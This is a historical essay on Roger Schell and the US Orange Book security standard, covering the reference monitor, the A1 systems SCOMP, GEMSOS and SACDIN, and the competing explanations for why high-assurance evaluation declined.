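# Roger Schell, the Orange Book and the lessons drawn for AI assurance standards

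## Roger Schell and the making of the Orange Book

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, was a United States government standard for judging the security of computer systems. The Computer Security Center, which the Defense Department had set up at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, published it in August 1983, and the department reissued it with revisions in 1985. It sorted systems into seven evaluation classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. Higher classes required more security features, and those near the top mainly required more assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a system does what its security policy says.

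Roger Schell, an Air Force colonel with a doctorate from MIT, was the Center's first deputy director and had final say over the standard's technical content. He wanted class A1 to certify systems that could withstand a determined adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service. Very few products reached that class, and people who took part still disagree about why. The same disagreement has resurfaced in arguments over how governments should set standards for AI.

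### From air defence to computer security

*An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012) records Schell's account of his career. Schell grew up in Montana, trained as an electrical engineer and joined the Air Force to work on radar. Few officers knew anything about computers, so the computer jobs came to him. By the mid-1960s he was managing the software of SAGE, the American air defence network.

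SAGE controlled BOMARC missiles, which carried nuclear warheads for use against incoming bombers. A study group concluded that the launch controls were safe, partly because operators had to turn two keys. Schell refused to sign the report. The keys only sent a signal to a computer, which gave the launch command. Safety therefore depended on the program, and nobody knew how to inspect a program and show that it would do its job and nothing else.

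During the Vietnam War, Schell built a system that took in highly sensitive intelligence and sent out unclassified data to help control aircraft. Programmers with high clearances wrote all of its software in closed facilities. These expensive precautions were meant to guard against subversion, in which an adversary plants hidden malicious functions in a system at any point in its life.

The Air Force then sent him to MIT, where he joined the team working on Multics, a time-sharing system that its designers conceived as a public computing utility. His professors steered him away from security, telling him that it had no answer and so suited students who never wanted to finish. He wrote his thesis on adding and removing hardware while a system runs. He also learned a result from the theory of computation that he, as an engineer, found deeply counterintuitive, which was that no general procedure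 can take a program and work out a specification of what it does. This explained the trouble with BOMARC. In 1971 he returned to the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts, expecting to build management information systems, but his superiors assigned him to computer security instead.

### Multilevel security and the reference monitor

Schell faced the problem of multilevel security, which is how to handle data of several classification levels on one system whose users hold different clearances. Military agencies had run classified jobs in batches, on machines in locked vaults. Time-sharing put many users on the same machine at once. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two Air Force cases from around 1970. The Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and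 crews. It wanted one computer for both, open to staff with no clearance. A Pentagon computing centre wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware had already looked at such requests. Its classified 1970 report, the Ware Report, concluded that existing technology could not protect classified data on a system that uncleared people also used. It added that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to have the necessary controls. These findings effectively ruled out the Airlift Command's request. Schell thought the report was correct but of little use to him, because it identified a hard problem and offered nothing he could build.

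Schell's commanding officer pressed him to get expert opinion behind the work, and Schell sponsored a panel to find solutions. Ted Glaser, a computer architect who had worked on Multics, chaired it, and James Anderson, a security consultant to the intelligence agencies, wrote its report. According to Lipner, the panel met six times between February and September 1972, though Schell remembered forty years later that it had dragged on for a couple of years. The panel recommended a research programme centred on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely.

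Schell told Yost that the idea was his and that he had assembled it from two parts. The computer scientist Butler Lampson had described access as a table of subjects, such as running programs, and objects, such as stores of data. Multics held all information in units called segments, which could serve as the objects, and its hardware could control access to them. A small piece of software close to the hardware could then enforce the policy for the whole machine, even if the rest of the operating system was unreliable. A colleague suggested calling this software the security kernel. The term came to mean the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor.

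The first audiences were unimpressed. At a workshop in Princeton, some people compared the idea to perpetual motion, and others said Schell was merely describing an operating system. According to Schell, the panel adopted it because nobody had a better proposal.

The kernel was to enforce mandatory access control, in which access depends on labels attached to data and users, and individual users cannot override the rules. The alternative, discretionary control, lets the owner of a file decide who may see it, but it is weak against malicious programs. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a text editor containing hidden code. The editor has the analyst's permissions, so it can quietly copy a Top Secret file to a place where anyone can read it. Under mandatory control the copy fails, because the system blocks a program working at Top Secret from writing to anything with a lower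 label. Schell commissioned mathematical models of this policy from two groups, one at the MITRE Corporation, the Air Force's technical adviser, and one at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted a theorem covering every program that might run on the kernel, including attacks its designers had never imagined.

### What the penetration tests showed

While the panel met, Anderson was also teaching Schell to break into computers. They found that the Pentagon's General Electric machines could not resist a professional attack. From an intelligence agency's computer, their team reached other machines on the network that the owners had believed unreachable. Schell also planted a trap door in the agency's computer. This hidden function gave full access to anyone who knew how to call it.

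Multics was a harder target. Honeywell, which sold it, had advertised it in the *Wall Street Journal* as fit for a company's most sensitive data. Air Force officers led by Paul Karger opened an account on MIT's machine as ordinary paying customers and broke in. When a Honeywell vice president came to see for himself, Karger typed a short command and printed the password of one of the visitors. The visitors' system administrator objected that the team must have found it in the rubbish. The team had him change his password, write down the new one and hand it to the vice president, and Karger printed that too. Honeywell then agreed to pay half the cost of adding mandatory controls to Multics. Schell said the finished version ran slightly faster than the standard one, although Honeywell's engineers had predicted that jobs would take four times as long.

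The usual response to such a break-in was "penetrate and patch", which meant attacking the system, fixing the flaws found and treating the result as secure. Schell came to think this hopeless. He liked to tell a story, which he had heard second-hand, about a project at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The testers repeatedly fixed the "last bug" and then found another. In the final round they installed a trap door and told their sponsors that no amount of penetration testing would find it.

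By themselves, the tests show only that certain systems of the early 1970s were weak. The larger claim rests on the trap door, whose trigger an adversary can make as obscure as he likes, and on the theorem Schell had learned at MIT. That theorem is about programs in general, so it does not rule out writing one small program so carefully that people can check all of it. The security kernel depended on this being possible.

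MITRE built a demonstration kernel on a minicomputer, and a larger effort, Project Guardian, aimed to put one underneath Multics. Schell estimated that the whole programme cost about $9 million between 1971 and 1976. The Pentagon's research office never liked it. Its last objection was that a secure multilevel system, "even if successful, would not be useful", because time-sharing wasted computers. By 1976 the funding had collapsed. Schell went to the Air War College and then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California.

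### From building systems to evaluating products

Steve Walker, who managed computer security research at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, continued to fund the work after Guardian. In 1978 he moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and around then he changed the strategy. The Anderson panel had assumed that the government would write specifications and contractors would build to them. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report did not discuss the computer industry, which had other customers to please. Under Walker's plan, the government would publish criteria, manufacturers would build their own products, and evaluators would rate the results.

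It is unclear exactly why Walker changed course. Sheila Brand, who later drafted the Orange Book, traced the change to a 1977 workshop on auditing computer security, but Lipner notes that the workshop's report does not explicitly call for evaluating commercial products. Manufacturers disliked the new plan less than the old one. After the ordeal of launching the System/360, IBM's managers had vowed never to introduce another new operating system, so they dismissed any talk of a security kernel.

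The NSA had always built its own hardware and software, but its systems were becoming too complex for that. Schell's superior there told him that the agency would have to buy commercial products and that the KGB might have built them. Schell's job was to evaluate such a product well enough for the NSA to trust it with the agency's most sensitive data. Schell sensed that his superior did not think this was possible.

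It was odd that the new Center went to the NSA, because in the mid-1970s almost the only thing the armed services had agreed on about it was that it should go somewhere else. Everyone using a given NSA system was cleared to the same high level, so the agency had no urgent need for multilevel machines. The services feared that it would set a standard nobody could meet, and that they would never get the systems they needed. Walker considered putting the Center at the main alternative, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. Schell said he had heard second-hand that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, did not believe the bureau would do an adequate job and volunteered his own agency.

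The directive that created the Center tried to address the services' worry by requiring an organisation "separate and distinct" from the NSA's cryptographers, who dominated the agency's security work. In *An Interview with Stephen Walker* (Yost, 2012), Walker said that there was tension between the two groups and that the computer security group had nothing to do with cryptography.

Schell was about to take a space programme post whose last few holders had become generals, but a letter from the Air Force Chief of Staff sent him to the NSA instead. He had heard that the Center already employed 35 people, but he found a list of 35 names of people scattered around Washington and a director who had another full-time job.

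### The classes and the threats behind them

The Orange Book groups its classes into four divisions, D, C, B and A. Lipner reports that the Center's first public draft and a talk by Schell suggested candidates for each class in May 1982, and the table includes them. The Center dropped these examples before publication.

| Class | Name | What it adds | Candidates in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; for systems that fail the higher classes | Unevaluated products |
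| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Logins, and users' control over access to their own data | Mature commercial systems such as Unix |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Finer control, audit trails, clearing of storage before reuse | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels and mandatory access control | A Honeywell system modified for military command |
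| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the policy, and a search for hidden channels that leak data | Multics, as the Pentagon used it |
| B3 | Security domains | A full reference monitor, free of code that security does not need | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced |
| A1 | Verified design | The features of B3, with a mathematical specification and verification of the design | Several kernel-based systems from military projects |

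Schell told Yost that he and Dan Edwards, an NSA veteran of the Anderson panel, designed the Orange Book's levels from the top down. They based the highest level on what it would take to deal with subversion, then removed requirements until the lower levels resembled products that companies already sold.

Each division of the Orange Book assumed a different threat. Division C assumed an amateur with no real resources, such as a bored college student. Division B assumed that an adversary might have written some of the applications, but that the operating system could be trusted and the system was in a protected place among cleared people. Division A assumed that the adversary could have tampered with the operating system too. Only division A dealt with subversion, and Schell thought nobody with secrets worth stealing should use anything less. He allowed the lower divisions for political reasons,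 and because a buyer might reasonably prefer an evaluated product to an unevaluated one. He also said that the link between divisions and threats was left unstated, so a buyer could not tell from a C2 rating alone how weak an adversary it assumed.

The drafts partly support his account. A 1979 report by Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had already set out seven levels, two years before Schell arrived, so he did not start from scratch, and he never claimed to. But Nibaldi required mandatory controls at every evaluated level except the lowest. The 1982 draft had two classes without them, C1 and C2, because the Center recognised that most commercial products had none. This looks very much like requirements being removed to suit the market.

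B1, a different kind of compromise, required labels and mandatory controls but, Schell said, almost no assurance beyond C2. He thought "C3" would have been as good a name. The Center's staff called it "training wheels", a phrase Schell credited to Anderson. Programmers would get used to writing applications for a system with labels, and customers could later move those applications to a stronger system. The 1982 draft had exempted B1 systems from the rule against writing classified data to a lower label. The final version restored the rule so that developers would not have to handle labels differently at B1 and B2. This approach assumed that manufacturers would go on to the higher classes, but few did.

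### Who wrote it

Schell described the Orange Book as a committee effort in which he made the final technical decisions. He credited Edwards with much of the framework. He said Brand, who worked for Edwards, was the author in the sense that she put the document together, but was not the main source of its technical content. Lipner calls Brand the primary author and lists Schell, Edwards and Nibaldi among the core contributors. Lipner reviewed the drafts and relied on Brand's copies of them for his history.

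Brand gave her own version to Slayton (2016), in *An Interview with Sheila Brand*. She had audited computer systems at the Department of Health and Human Services before joining the Center in May 1982 as its head of standards, with no staff. Her superiors gave her a pamphlet of about 30 pages, which she attributed to Nibaldi, and asked her to turn it into a standard. She sent it to 200 people in government and industry, got about 100 replies, and had a new draft by November. She added material on auditing and a set of control objectives, which explained what the requirements were for. She left out the reference monitor, and she recalled that Schell was "trembling with rage".

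She told Slayton that she did all the writing, and she credited the ideas to the people behind the pamphlet. She joked that her major contribution was the cover, which she had insisted on printing in orange when the NSA's publisher offered beige or grey.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The draft that the Center released in the month Brand arrived already had nearly the same classes as the final book, so she cannot have designed them. She wrote the text and ran the consultation. The structure came from MITRE's earlier work, which Edwards and Schell reshaped, and Schell used the final say he claimed in the dispute over the reference monitor. He retired from the Air Force in 1984, the year before the Defense Department reissued the book.

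## What Class A1 required, and three systems built to it

Classes A1 and B3 required the same security features and the same architecture, built around a full reference monitor. A1 also required the developer to produce more evidence that the features worked. For A1, the final text of the Orange Book, which the Department of Defense (1985) issued as a standard, required such evidence at every step from the written security policy to the copy of the software that reached the customer.

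### From the policy to the code

The developer began with a mathematical model of the policy. The best-known model came from David Bell and Len LaPadula at MITRE, one of the two groups Schell had commissioned. In it, every running program and every store of data has a label made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program may read data only if the program's label dominates the data's, and may write data only if the data's label dominates the program's. So a Secret program cannot read a Top Secret file, and a Top Secret program cannot write to a Secret one.

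Bell and LaPadula proved that each operation their rules permit leaves a secure system secure, so no sequence of these operations can make it insecure. Both B3 and A1 required a formal model with a proof.

The next step was to specify the design. A B3 developer described, usually in English, all the kernel behaviour that a program outside it could observe, including error messages, and then gave "a convincing argument" that this description fitted the model. An A1 developer had to do this and also write a formal top-level specification, which described the same behaviour in mathematical language. The developer had to prove that the formal specification fitted the model wherever software tools existed to help, and could argue informally where they did not. The Center endorsed particular tools for this work. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) note in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that the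 American government came to class some theorem-proving programs as auxiliary military equipment for export control.

The proof covered only the design, which is why the class was called "Verified Design". The developer mapped each element of the formal specification to the source code, by hand if necessary, and argued informally that the two matched. If this mapping missed a coding error, the proof would not catch it.

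This was one reason to build a kernel in strict layers. Schell told Yost that the code should work as a "proof sketch", in which each layer is a lemma for the layer above and never depends on that layer. He had learned this style at MIT from Edsger Dijkstra, who was visiting. Schell had doubted Dijkstra's claims about error-free programs, and Dijkstra told him to try it. Schell rewrote a Multics start-up program of about a thousand lines in layers, and when it ran the first time, he assumed he had loaded the wrong tape.

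The developer also had to look for covert channels, which pass information in violation of the policy without using the system's normal means of communication. For example, if a Top Secret program fills a shared disk, a Secret program that tries to save a file gets an error and so receives one bit of information. Programs can also signal by slowing each other down. A1 required the developer to use formal methods in the search, estimate each channel's maximum speed, and justify every channel that remained.

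The standard's guideline treated covert channels above 100 bits per second as too fast, because many terminals ran at about that speed. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings. This was a compromise, since even at one bit per second, a 56-bit key for DES, the American encryption standard at the time, would leak in under a minute.

Two further requirements dealt with tampering. From the start of design, the developer had to control every change to the model, the specifications, the code and the security-relevant hardware. This included protecting the master copy and comparing each new version with the last to confirm that it contained only the intended changes. B3 required a narrower form of this control. Only A1 required trusted distribution, a set of procedures that let a customer confirm that a delivery exactly matched the master copy.

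Finally, the Center's own team tested the product. For division A, the team needed at least three people, two of them with master's degrees. They had to spend three to six months on testing and devise at least 25 attacks of their own. Division C required two people and five attacks. A design flaw found in A1 testing was enough to deny the rating, but the developer could correct a few mistakes in the code.

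The standard left several requirements to a future class "beyond A1", including proofs about the source code itself, fuller treatment of timing channels, checks on compilers and hardware, and a rule that only cleared people could design the system. The last two matter for Schell's claim that division A dealt with subversion, because an A1 developer could employ uncleared programmers and use an unverified compiler. The testers did examine the compiled code as well as the source, so a planted function had to get past several independent checks. A1 made subversion much harder to hide, but the text does not show that it ruled subversion out.

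### How a lock can leak

Project Guardian, the attempt to put a kernel underneath Multics, ran into a problem that shows how strict the model's rules are. A Top Secret program often needs to read a file that a Secret program keeps updating. The rules allow this. But an update can take several writes, and a program that reads the file during an update gets a mixture of old and new data. Operating systems normally solved this with a lock. The reader sets the lock, and the writer waits until the reader releases it.

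But the writer can tell whether the lock is on. Suppose an adversary has hidden code in both programs. Once a second, the Top Secret program sets the lock to send a one or leaves it off to send a zero, and the Secret program checks whether it has to wait. This can leak a Top Secret document bit by bit, even though the Secret program never opens a Top Secret file. With many locks, the Top Secret program can send many bits at once.

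Relabeling the lock does not help. If the lock is Secret, a Top Secret program writes to something below its own level, and if the lock is Top Secret, a Secret program reads something above its own level. Schell therefore regarded the lock as a plain flaw and refused to call it a covert channel.

David Reed and Raj Kanodia, who worked on the project at MIT, solved this with event counts, counters that only go up. In a simple version, the Secret program adds one to a counter called "started" before each update and one to a counter called "finished" afterwards. The Top Secret program reads "finished", copies the file, and then reads "started". If the numbers match, no update overlapped with the copying. If they differ, the program throws the copy away and tries again.

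The Top Secret program never changes anything that the Secret program can read. If the file is busy, it may have to retry many times, but the Secret program never has to wait for it. The two programs still share a machine, so one might signal by slowing the other, and the covert channel analysis has to account for that. Schell believed that every secure system built since then either used event counts or was flawed.

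A program running on the kernel can only call the kernel's operations in some order, and the theorem covers every order. The guarantee can therefore hold "for all possible programs", the phrase Schell used for the theorem he wanted, without anyone inspecting the Top Secret program or guessing what its author intended. The result Schell learned at MIT doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof doesn't require anyone to work out what an arbitrary program does.

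The guarantee has exceptions because some programs need permission to break the rule against writing to lower labels, such as one that releases a document after an official has declassified it. People had to check these "trusted subjects" separately. MacKenzie and Pottinger name trusted subjects and covert channels as the two things that made the formal analysis of security harder than it had first appeared. The theorem also covered only disclosure, while some military users cared more about whether anyone could alter their data.

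### SACDIN

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American land-based nuclear missiles, was one of those users. In the account Schell gave Yost, the Soviet Union was putting missiles on trains, so SAC needed to retarget its Minuteman missiles quickly by sending target data electronically. A subverted system might change a target from Moscow to New York. SAC's computing staff assured their commander that the contractors were handling security, but Schell told the commander otherwise. He spoke to the responsible colonel's office on a Friday, and the colonel had gone by the time Schell called again on Monday.

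Schell's office then helped write the tender for the missile-control communications system, later called SACDIN. Bidders had to supply a security kernel and a formal model. They also had to follow a version of Bell and LaPadula's model that Ken Biba had adapted to protect data against corruption. Under Biba's rules, a less trusted program cannot alter more trusted data.

Contractors, with IBM among the loudest, protested that nobody could deliver this, and the Air Force withdrew the tender. Schell's office offered to show MITRE's demonstration kernel, which it said already did everything the tender required, but nobody wanted to see it. His superiors ordered him to remove every mention of a security kernel. He had the tender on a text editor, which was unusual at the time, so he replaced the term throughout with something like "access isolation mechanism" and left the definitions unchanged.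 Reviewers searched for the old term and didn't find it, and the Air Force reissued the tender. The bidders could not easily repeat their protest. IBM won, hired Biba and built the system.

Schell said that SACDIN would have been an A1 system. But the tender predates the Orange Book, and he thought he had left before IBM delivered the system, so "A1-like" is a safer description, and even that rests on his word. His story is better evidence about the bidders than about the system's security. They had called the requirement impossible, but one accepted it once there was no other way to get the contract. Schell saw SACDIN still running at a Minuteman site around 2000. Some years later, an official told him that spare parts had run out and there was no A1 system to replace it.

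### SCOMP

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, is much better documented. Project Guardian was designing a secure Multics that would have needed a separate computer to handle its communications, and SCOMP began as that computer. Schell was the main architect of the plan and paid for the work partly with Pentagon money intended for paper and printer ribbons.

Honeywell started from an ordinary minicomputer and added hardware for segments and for protection rings, which are nested levels of privilege. Schell wanted to show manufacturers that they could support a kernel without redesigning their machines. The hardware needed checking too, and *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) Hardware Verification*, a contractor's report for the Air Force, assessed two logic simulators and recommended ways to verify such a processor. Then the Multics kernel lost its funding, which left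 Honeywell's front end without a system to serve. SCOMP became a product in its own right, with an operating system called STOP.

Honeywell requested an evaluation of its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) between July and September 1982, about a year before the Orange Book came out. Padilla and Benzel (1985), in *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*, reported that the system met every A1 requirement in the August 1983 text. Their report is dated 23 September 1985, but Glass (1985) had written that January in *Unix (In)Security*, a post on the Usenet discussion network, that the Center had already certified SCOMP. The process therefore took at most about two and a half years from request to rating. The three to six months in the standard covered only testing.

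The evaluators examined both kinds of access control, the audit records and the trusted path, which is a connection to the system that a malicious program cannot fake. They also had to judge the proofs. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification*, a paper written during the evaluation, describes SCOMP as the first commercially available operating system with formal verification, and the first to be evaluated against A1's verification requirements.

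Explaining the rating to other Usenet readers, Glass wrote that the kernel and trusted software had been "formally specified and verified", which readers could easily take as a claim about the code. Padilla and Benzel were more careful. They reported that all the implementation flaws found in testing had been corrected, but did not guarantee that the system had no others.

### GEMSOS and BLACKER

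GEMSOS came from Gemini Computers, which Schell co-founded around the time he went to the NSA. He said he took no part in its daily business while he was at the Center, and he joined full time after leaving the Air Force. Gemini's engineers drew on a secure file-storage system that he had designed at the Naval Postgraduate School with CIA money. He had planned it for Intel's forthcoming x86 processors and had advised Intel on making them suitable for a security kernel. The chips had segments and protection rings built in, so Gemini did not need special hardware of the kind Honeywell had added for SCOMP.

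At first Gemini aimed only for B3, because it had no staff for formal verification and saw no market for A1. Its first big contract came from BLACKER, an NSA programme to build what Schell described as a high-assurance virtual private network. It would protect data of different classification levels as they crossed a shared network. The contractor, Unisys, needed an A1 operating system for the component that controlled access. Schell repeated a story, without vouching for it, that Unisys could meet either the performance or the security requirement but not both, and that it asked the government which it wanted.

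GEMSOS was already under evaluation at the NSA, so the government told Unisys to find out whether it was fast enough. Unisys sent Gemini a specification that covered performance far more than security. Schell suggested that Unisys did not want a start-up to embarrass it. By his account, GEMSOS passed all the performance tests and met the A1 requirements.

He was talking about his own product, and he did not give dates for the evaluation or describe what the evaluators examined. If he was right, though, BLACKER is useful evidence against the complaint that high assurance makes a system too slow, because a large contractor had set the speed requirements and had no obvious reason to make them easy.

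### The missing general-purpose system

On this evidence, companies could build A1 systems for narrow jobs. SACDIN carried messages for one command, and GEMSOS controlled access to one network. A kernel for a narrow job can be small, which leaves less to specify and prove. SCOMP may have been more versatile. The Usenet poster whom Glass was answering described it as compatible with Unix calls, but also thought it was a candidate for class A2, which did not exist.

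A general-purpose operating system has to do much more, and some of its ordinary functions are hard to arrange in layers. Schell gave the example of moving pages of memory, which earlier systems had always done with information from higher layers. MITRE's demonstration kernel did too little to run into such problems, but the MIT researchers worked out techniques for them. Schell said they had a formal specification and a fairly detailed design for the Multics kernel when the money ran out. He took this as proof that they knew how to build it. But a design is weaker evidence than a working system, whose performance can be measured and whose code can be searched for flaws.

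Multics eventually reached B2 without the kernel, according to Multicians, a website about the system's history. Digital Equipment Corporation later tried to build an A1 kernel for its VAX computers but cancelled it before it reached the market.

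## Why high-assurance evaluation declined

Lipner counted 76 evaluations completed under the Orange Book between 1984 and 1998. Of these, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and one at C1. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1. The total overstates how many different products were evaluated, because it includes repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

The Center had hoped that companies would move up from class to class. Smith (2013), an engineer who had worked on high-assurance systems, charted government security evaluations up to 2006 in the talk *TCSEC* and found that few products had ever changed their assurance level.

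By the late 1980s the Center had shifted its attention to the lower classes, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This was meant to create demand so that vendors would fill the Center's list of evaluated products. Evaluations did increase, with 46 of the 76 coming after 1992, including 28 in 1994 and 1995. But most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so agencies could obey the policy without changing what they bought.

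The policy may still have improved ordinary products. Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) credits it with helping to make Windows NT more secure. But C2 did not require mandatory access controls, and Schell thought it adequate only against amateur attackers. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996 Windows NT's C2 rating covered only stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

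### Schell's explanation

Schell and Lipner explain the decline very differently, and both had commercial interests in the matter. After Gemini, Schell co-founded Aesec, another high-assurance company, and was an executive there when he gave the interviews quoted here. Lipner managed the group at Digital that built the VAX security kernel, and he decided to cancel the kernel. He later created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, its process for building security into its ordinary software.

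Schell told Yost that companies took an interest only where they saw a market. They believed, as he did, that government tenders would start to require A1 for some systems and B2 for others, but this mostly didn't happen. Even during the drafting, companies had plenty to say about the lower classes and almost nothing about A1, because their decision-makers did not believe there was a market for it.

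Schell saw from SACDIN that buyers needed to insist on security, since the project found a builder once the kernel was a firm condition of the contract. MacKenzie and Pottinger support him, quoting a complaint that tenders would imply strong security requirements, which buyers then "waived, watered down".

Procurement rules also hindered high-assurance evaluation. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls an Air Force requirement for a B2 operating system. Multics was the only one on the list, so the procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Many other tenders specified A1 for systems whose users nearly all had full clearance, where B1 would have been enough. One specified A2, a class that existed only in the drafts. Schaefer, who had become the Center's chief scientist in 1982, had to argue for the lower classes.

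Schell also disagreed with how the Center spent its money. He wanted the government to pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost at B3, and charge vendors for the rest. But he had no answer when officials asked how the government could bill IBM for a C2 evaluation, so the government paid for all evaluations. In the end, 61 of the 76 were at B1 or below.

Then the Center lost its independence. The NSA merged its computer security work with its communications security work in 1985, the year after Schell retired, and absorbed the Center's research and evaluation functions in 1990. Schell said that within two years of the change none of the leading experts remained. As deputy director he had fought to stop companies from hiring his engineers, but a few years after the merger he saw almost nobody there he would have wanted at Gemini.

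He blamed the lack of a career path for computer security staff and speculated that the end of the Cold War had contributed, though that came too late to explain a merger in 1985. The merger also cannot explain all of the Center's staffing problems. Schaefer says that experienced developers preferred building systems to checking other people's, and that vendors complained about the young graduates the Center hired instead.

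Schell's most specific first-hand evidence concerns MISSI, a multilevel security programme that the NSA had promised. He said that Gemini had 30 good prospects and that all of them decided to wait for MISSI. Because the NSA was both building MISSI and certifying systems, customers assumed that it would pass certification. Gemini could not promise that its own system would. MISSI "never came". Some of these prospects might not have bought from Gemini anyway, and may have used MISSI as a polite way to say no.

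Dan Schnackenberg of Boeing made a stronger claim, relayed by David Bell, that MISSI put all the A1 vendors out of business. Schell repeated it in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He said he had personally seen "that kind of activity". He also named several later programmes, including NetTop and SELinux, and said none had ever produced an A1 evaluation.

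The rest of his list concerns people who, he thought, did not want the problem solved. Here the evidence is thinner:

- **Contractors.** Schell had heard that a vice president at an aerospace company silenced a researcher who wanted to build a reusable multilevel client, because the company earned more by solving the problem afresh for each customer. Someone at another aerospace company told him directly that his bosses had no interest in A1 because the customer wasn't insisting on it. This is a complaint about weak demand, and hardly a sign of sabotage.
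- **Security vendors.** In the late 1990s Schell advised the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies that wanted a more accountable system of digital certificates, running on something like an A1 platform. A vendor helped them build a prototype, but a competitor bought that vendor and declared its contracts void. The group gave up, blaming vested interests. Schell was there for this, but the competitor's motive is his inference.
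- **Researchers.** He cited reports that researchers had fought against making the Orange Book a standard because it dampened interest in new research. Schaefer remembers a similar objection, but from government agencies.
- **Intelligence agencies.** An agency that exploits flaws in other people's systems has a reason to leave them unfixed. For this Schell relied on the security writer Bruce Schneier. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a related worry, that adversaries with secure computers would be harder to spy on, as one reason for export controls. So the motive existed, but neither source shows that it kept A1 systems from American buyers.

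### Controls that users resisted

Lipner thinks the Orange Book failed mainly because it demanded things that customers did not value. By 1990, he writes, it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Companies had no equivalent of military clearances. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their data than about its disclosure.

The military had trouble with the controls too. In the Military Message Experiment, the Naval Research Laboratory studied electronic mail at several classification levels. Lipner says it showed that a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was "almost unusable" for this purpose, and hard to use securely. Under the model's rules, a user working at Top Secret cannot delete a Secret message or mark it as answered, because either action would write to a lower level.

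Schaefer had seen something similar during the Vietnam War with ADEPT-50, an early multilevel system used in the Pentagon. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and allowed access only to people who could open everything the user had opened. Often this left only one person with access, and sometimes users could not reopen their own files.

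Exempting some programs, called trusted subjects, from the security rules made high-assurance systems easier to use, but Lipner points out that these exemptions undermined the mathematical guarantee.

In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the guarantee itself with an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by moving every program and file to the lowest security level. No program can then read above its own label, so McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held, even though anyone could read anything. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, it is controversial whether this refutes the model. A designer can rule out System Z by forbidding such label changes, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out.

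The one apparent success was at the Pentagon computing centre that had asked for a multilevel system in 1970, where informal reports suggested that mandatory controls were useful. Its needs were simple, since models only had to pass upwards from the programmers to the analysts. Email, by contrast, moves in many directions, and as computers joined networks, more of their work came to resemble email. Lipner thinks the Center's leaders came to accept these limits, and that this probably helped push them towards C2.

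### Rules that kept changing

The rating of IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, was an early shock. The Center's 1982 draft had named RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it became the only product ever to receive C1. Lipner recalls that RACF did not clear old data from storage before reuse, because IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, says the problem was that customers could switch off the audit trail to gain speed. Under either account, the evaluators were applying a requirement already in the Orange Book.

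Other disputes were harder to foresee. For example, the book required control over "named objects", and people argued over whether these included the channels programs use to send each other messages. The Center's online forum for such questions gathered more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator wrote there in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

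When Schaefer and the other authors were asked what a phrase meant, they often disagreed, so evaluators began to treat their interpretations as case law. Each could take weeks to years to settle, and meanwhile a company might have to choose a design without knowing whether it would pass. Schaefer says interpretations always seemed to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". In at least two cases, one at A1 and one at B2, he pressed senior managers to break a stalemate. Some companies abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete during the evaluation.

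The book's structure could also produce absurd results. KVM, a kernel-based system for IBM mainframes, had been one of the Center's own candidates for A1. It divided the mainframe into virtual machines that could each serve several people, but the kernel could not distinguish between people using the same virtual machine. Schaefer says KVM would have failed the basic requirement for individual accountability and received a D, despite meeting A1's architecture and verification requirements.

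Paperwork was another problem. The Orange Book required little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on detailed design documents, saying they could not understand the products without them. Companies hired people to write these for the evaluators, and Lipner says the developers did not use them. Documents written after the design is finished cannot improve it, though they may help an outsider find mistakes in it.

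These complaints count against the process more than against the idea of high assurance. Schaefer still thought seven fixed classes had been the right choice, and regretted that almost no system on the market offered protection equal to that of B2 Multics or A1 GEMSOS.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital's attempt to build an A1 system is the best test of these explanations, because a major manufacturer completed most of the work and then stopped. Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but did not begin full field tests until late 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

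Lipner told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling the product was better than living with an unprofitable one. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users.

Paul Karger had led the break-in to Multics and later worked on the kernel. In 1991 he and his colleagues called the export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems "extremely onerous" and thought the controls would probably have hindered many sales, including some to America's closest NATO partners. Schell told Muehlhauser that export controls were a major reason for the cancellation, though the passage he quoted makes a slightly weaker claim.

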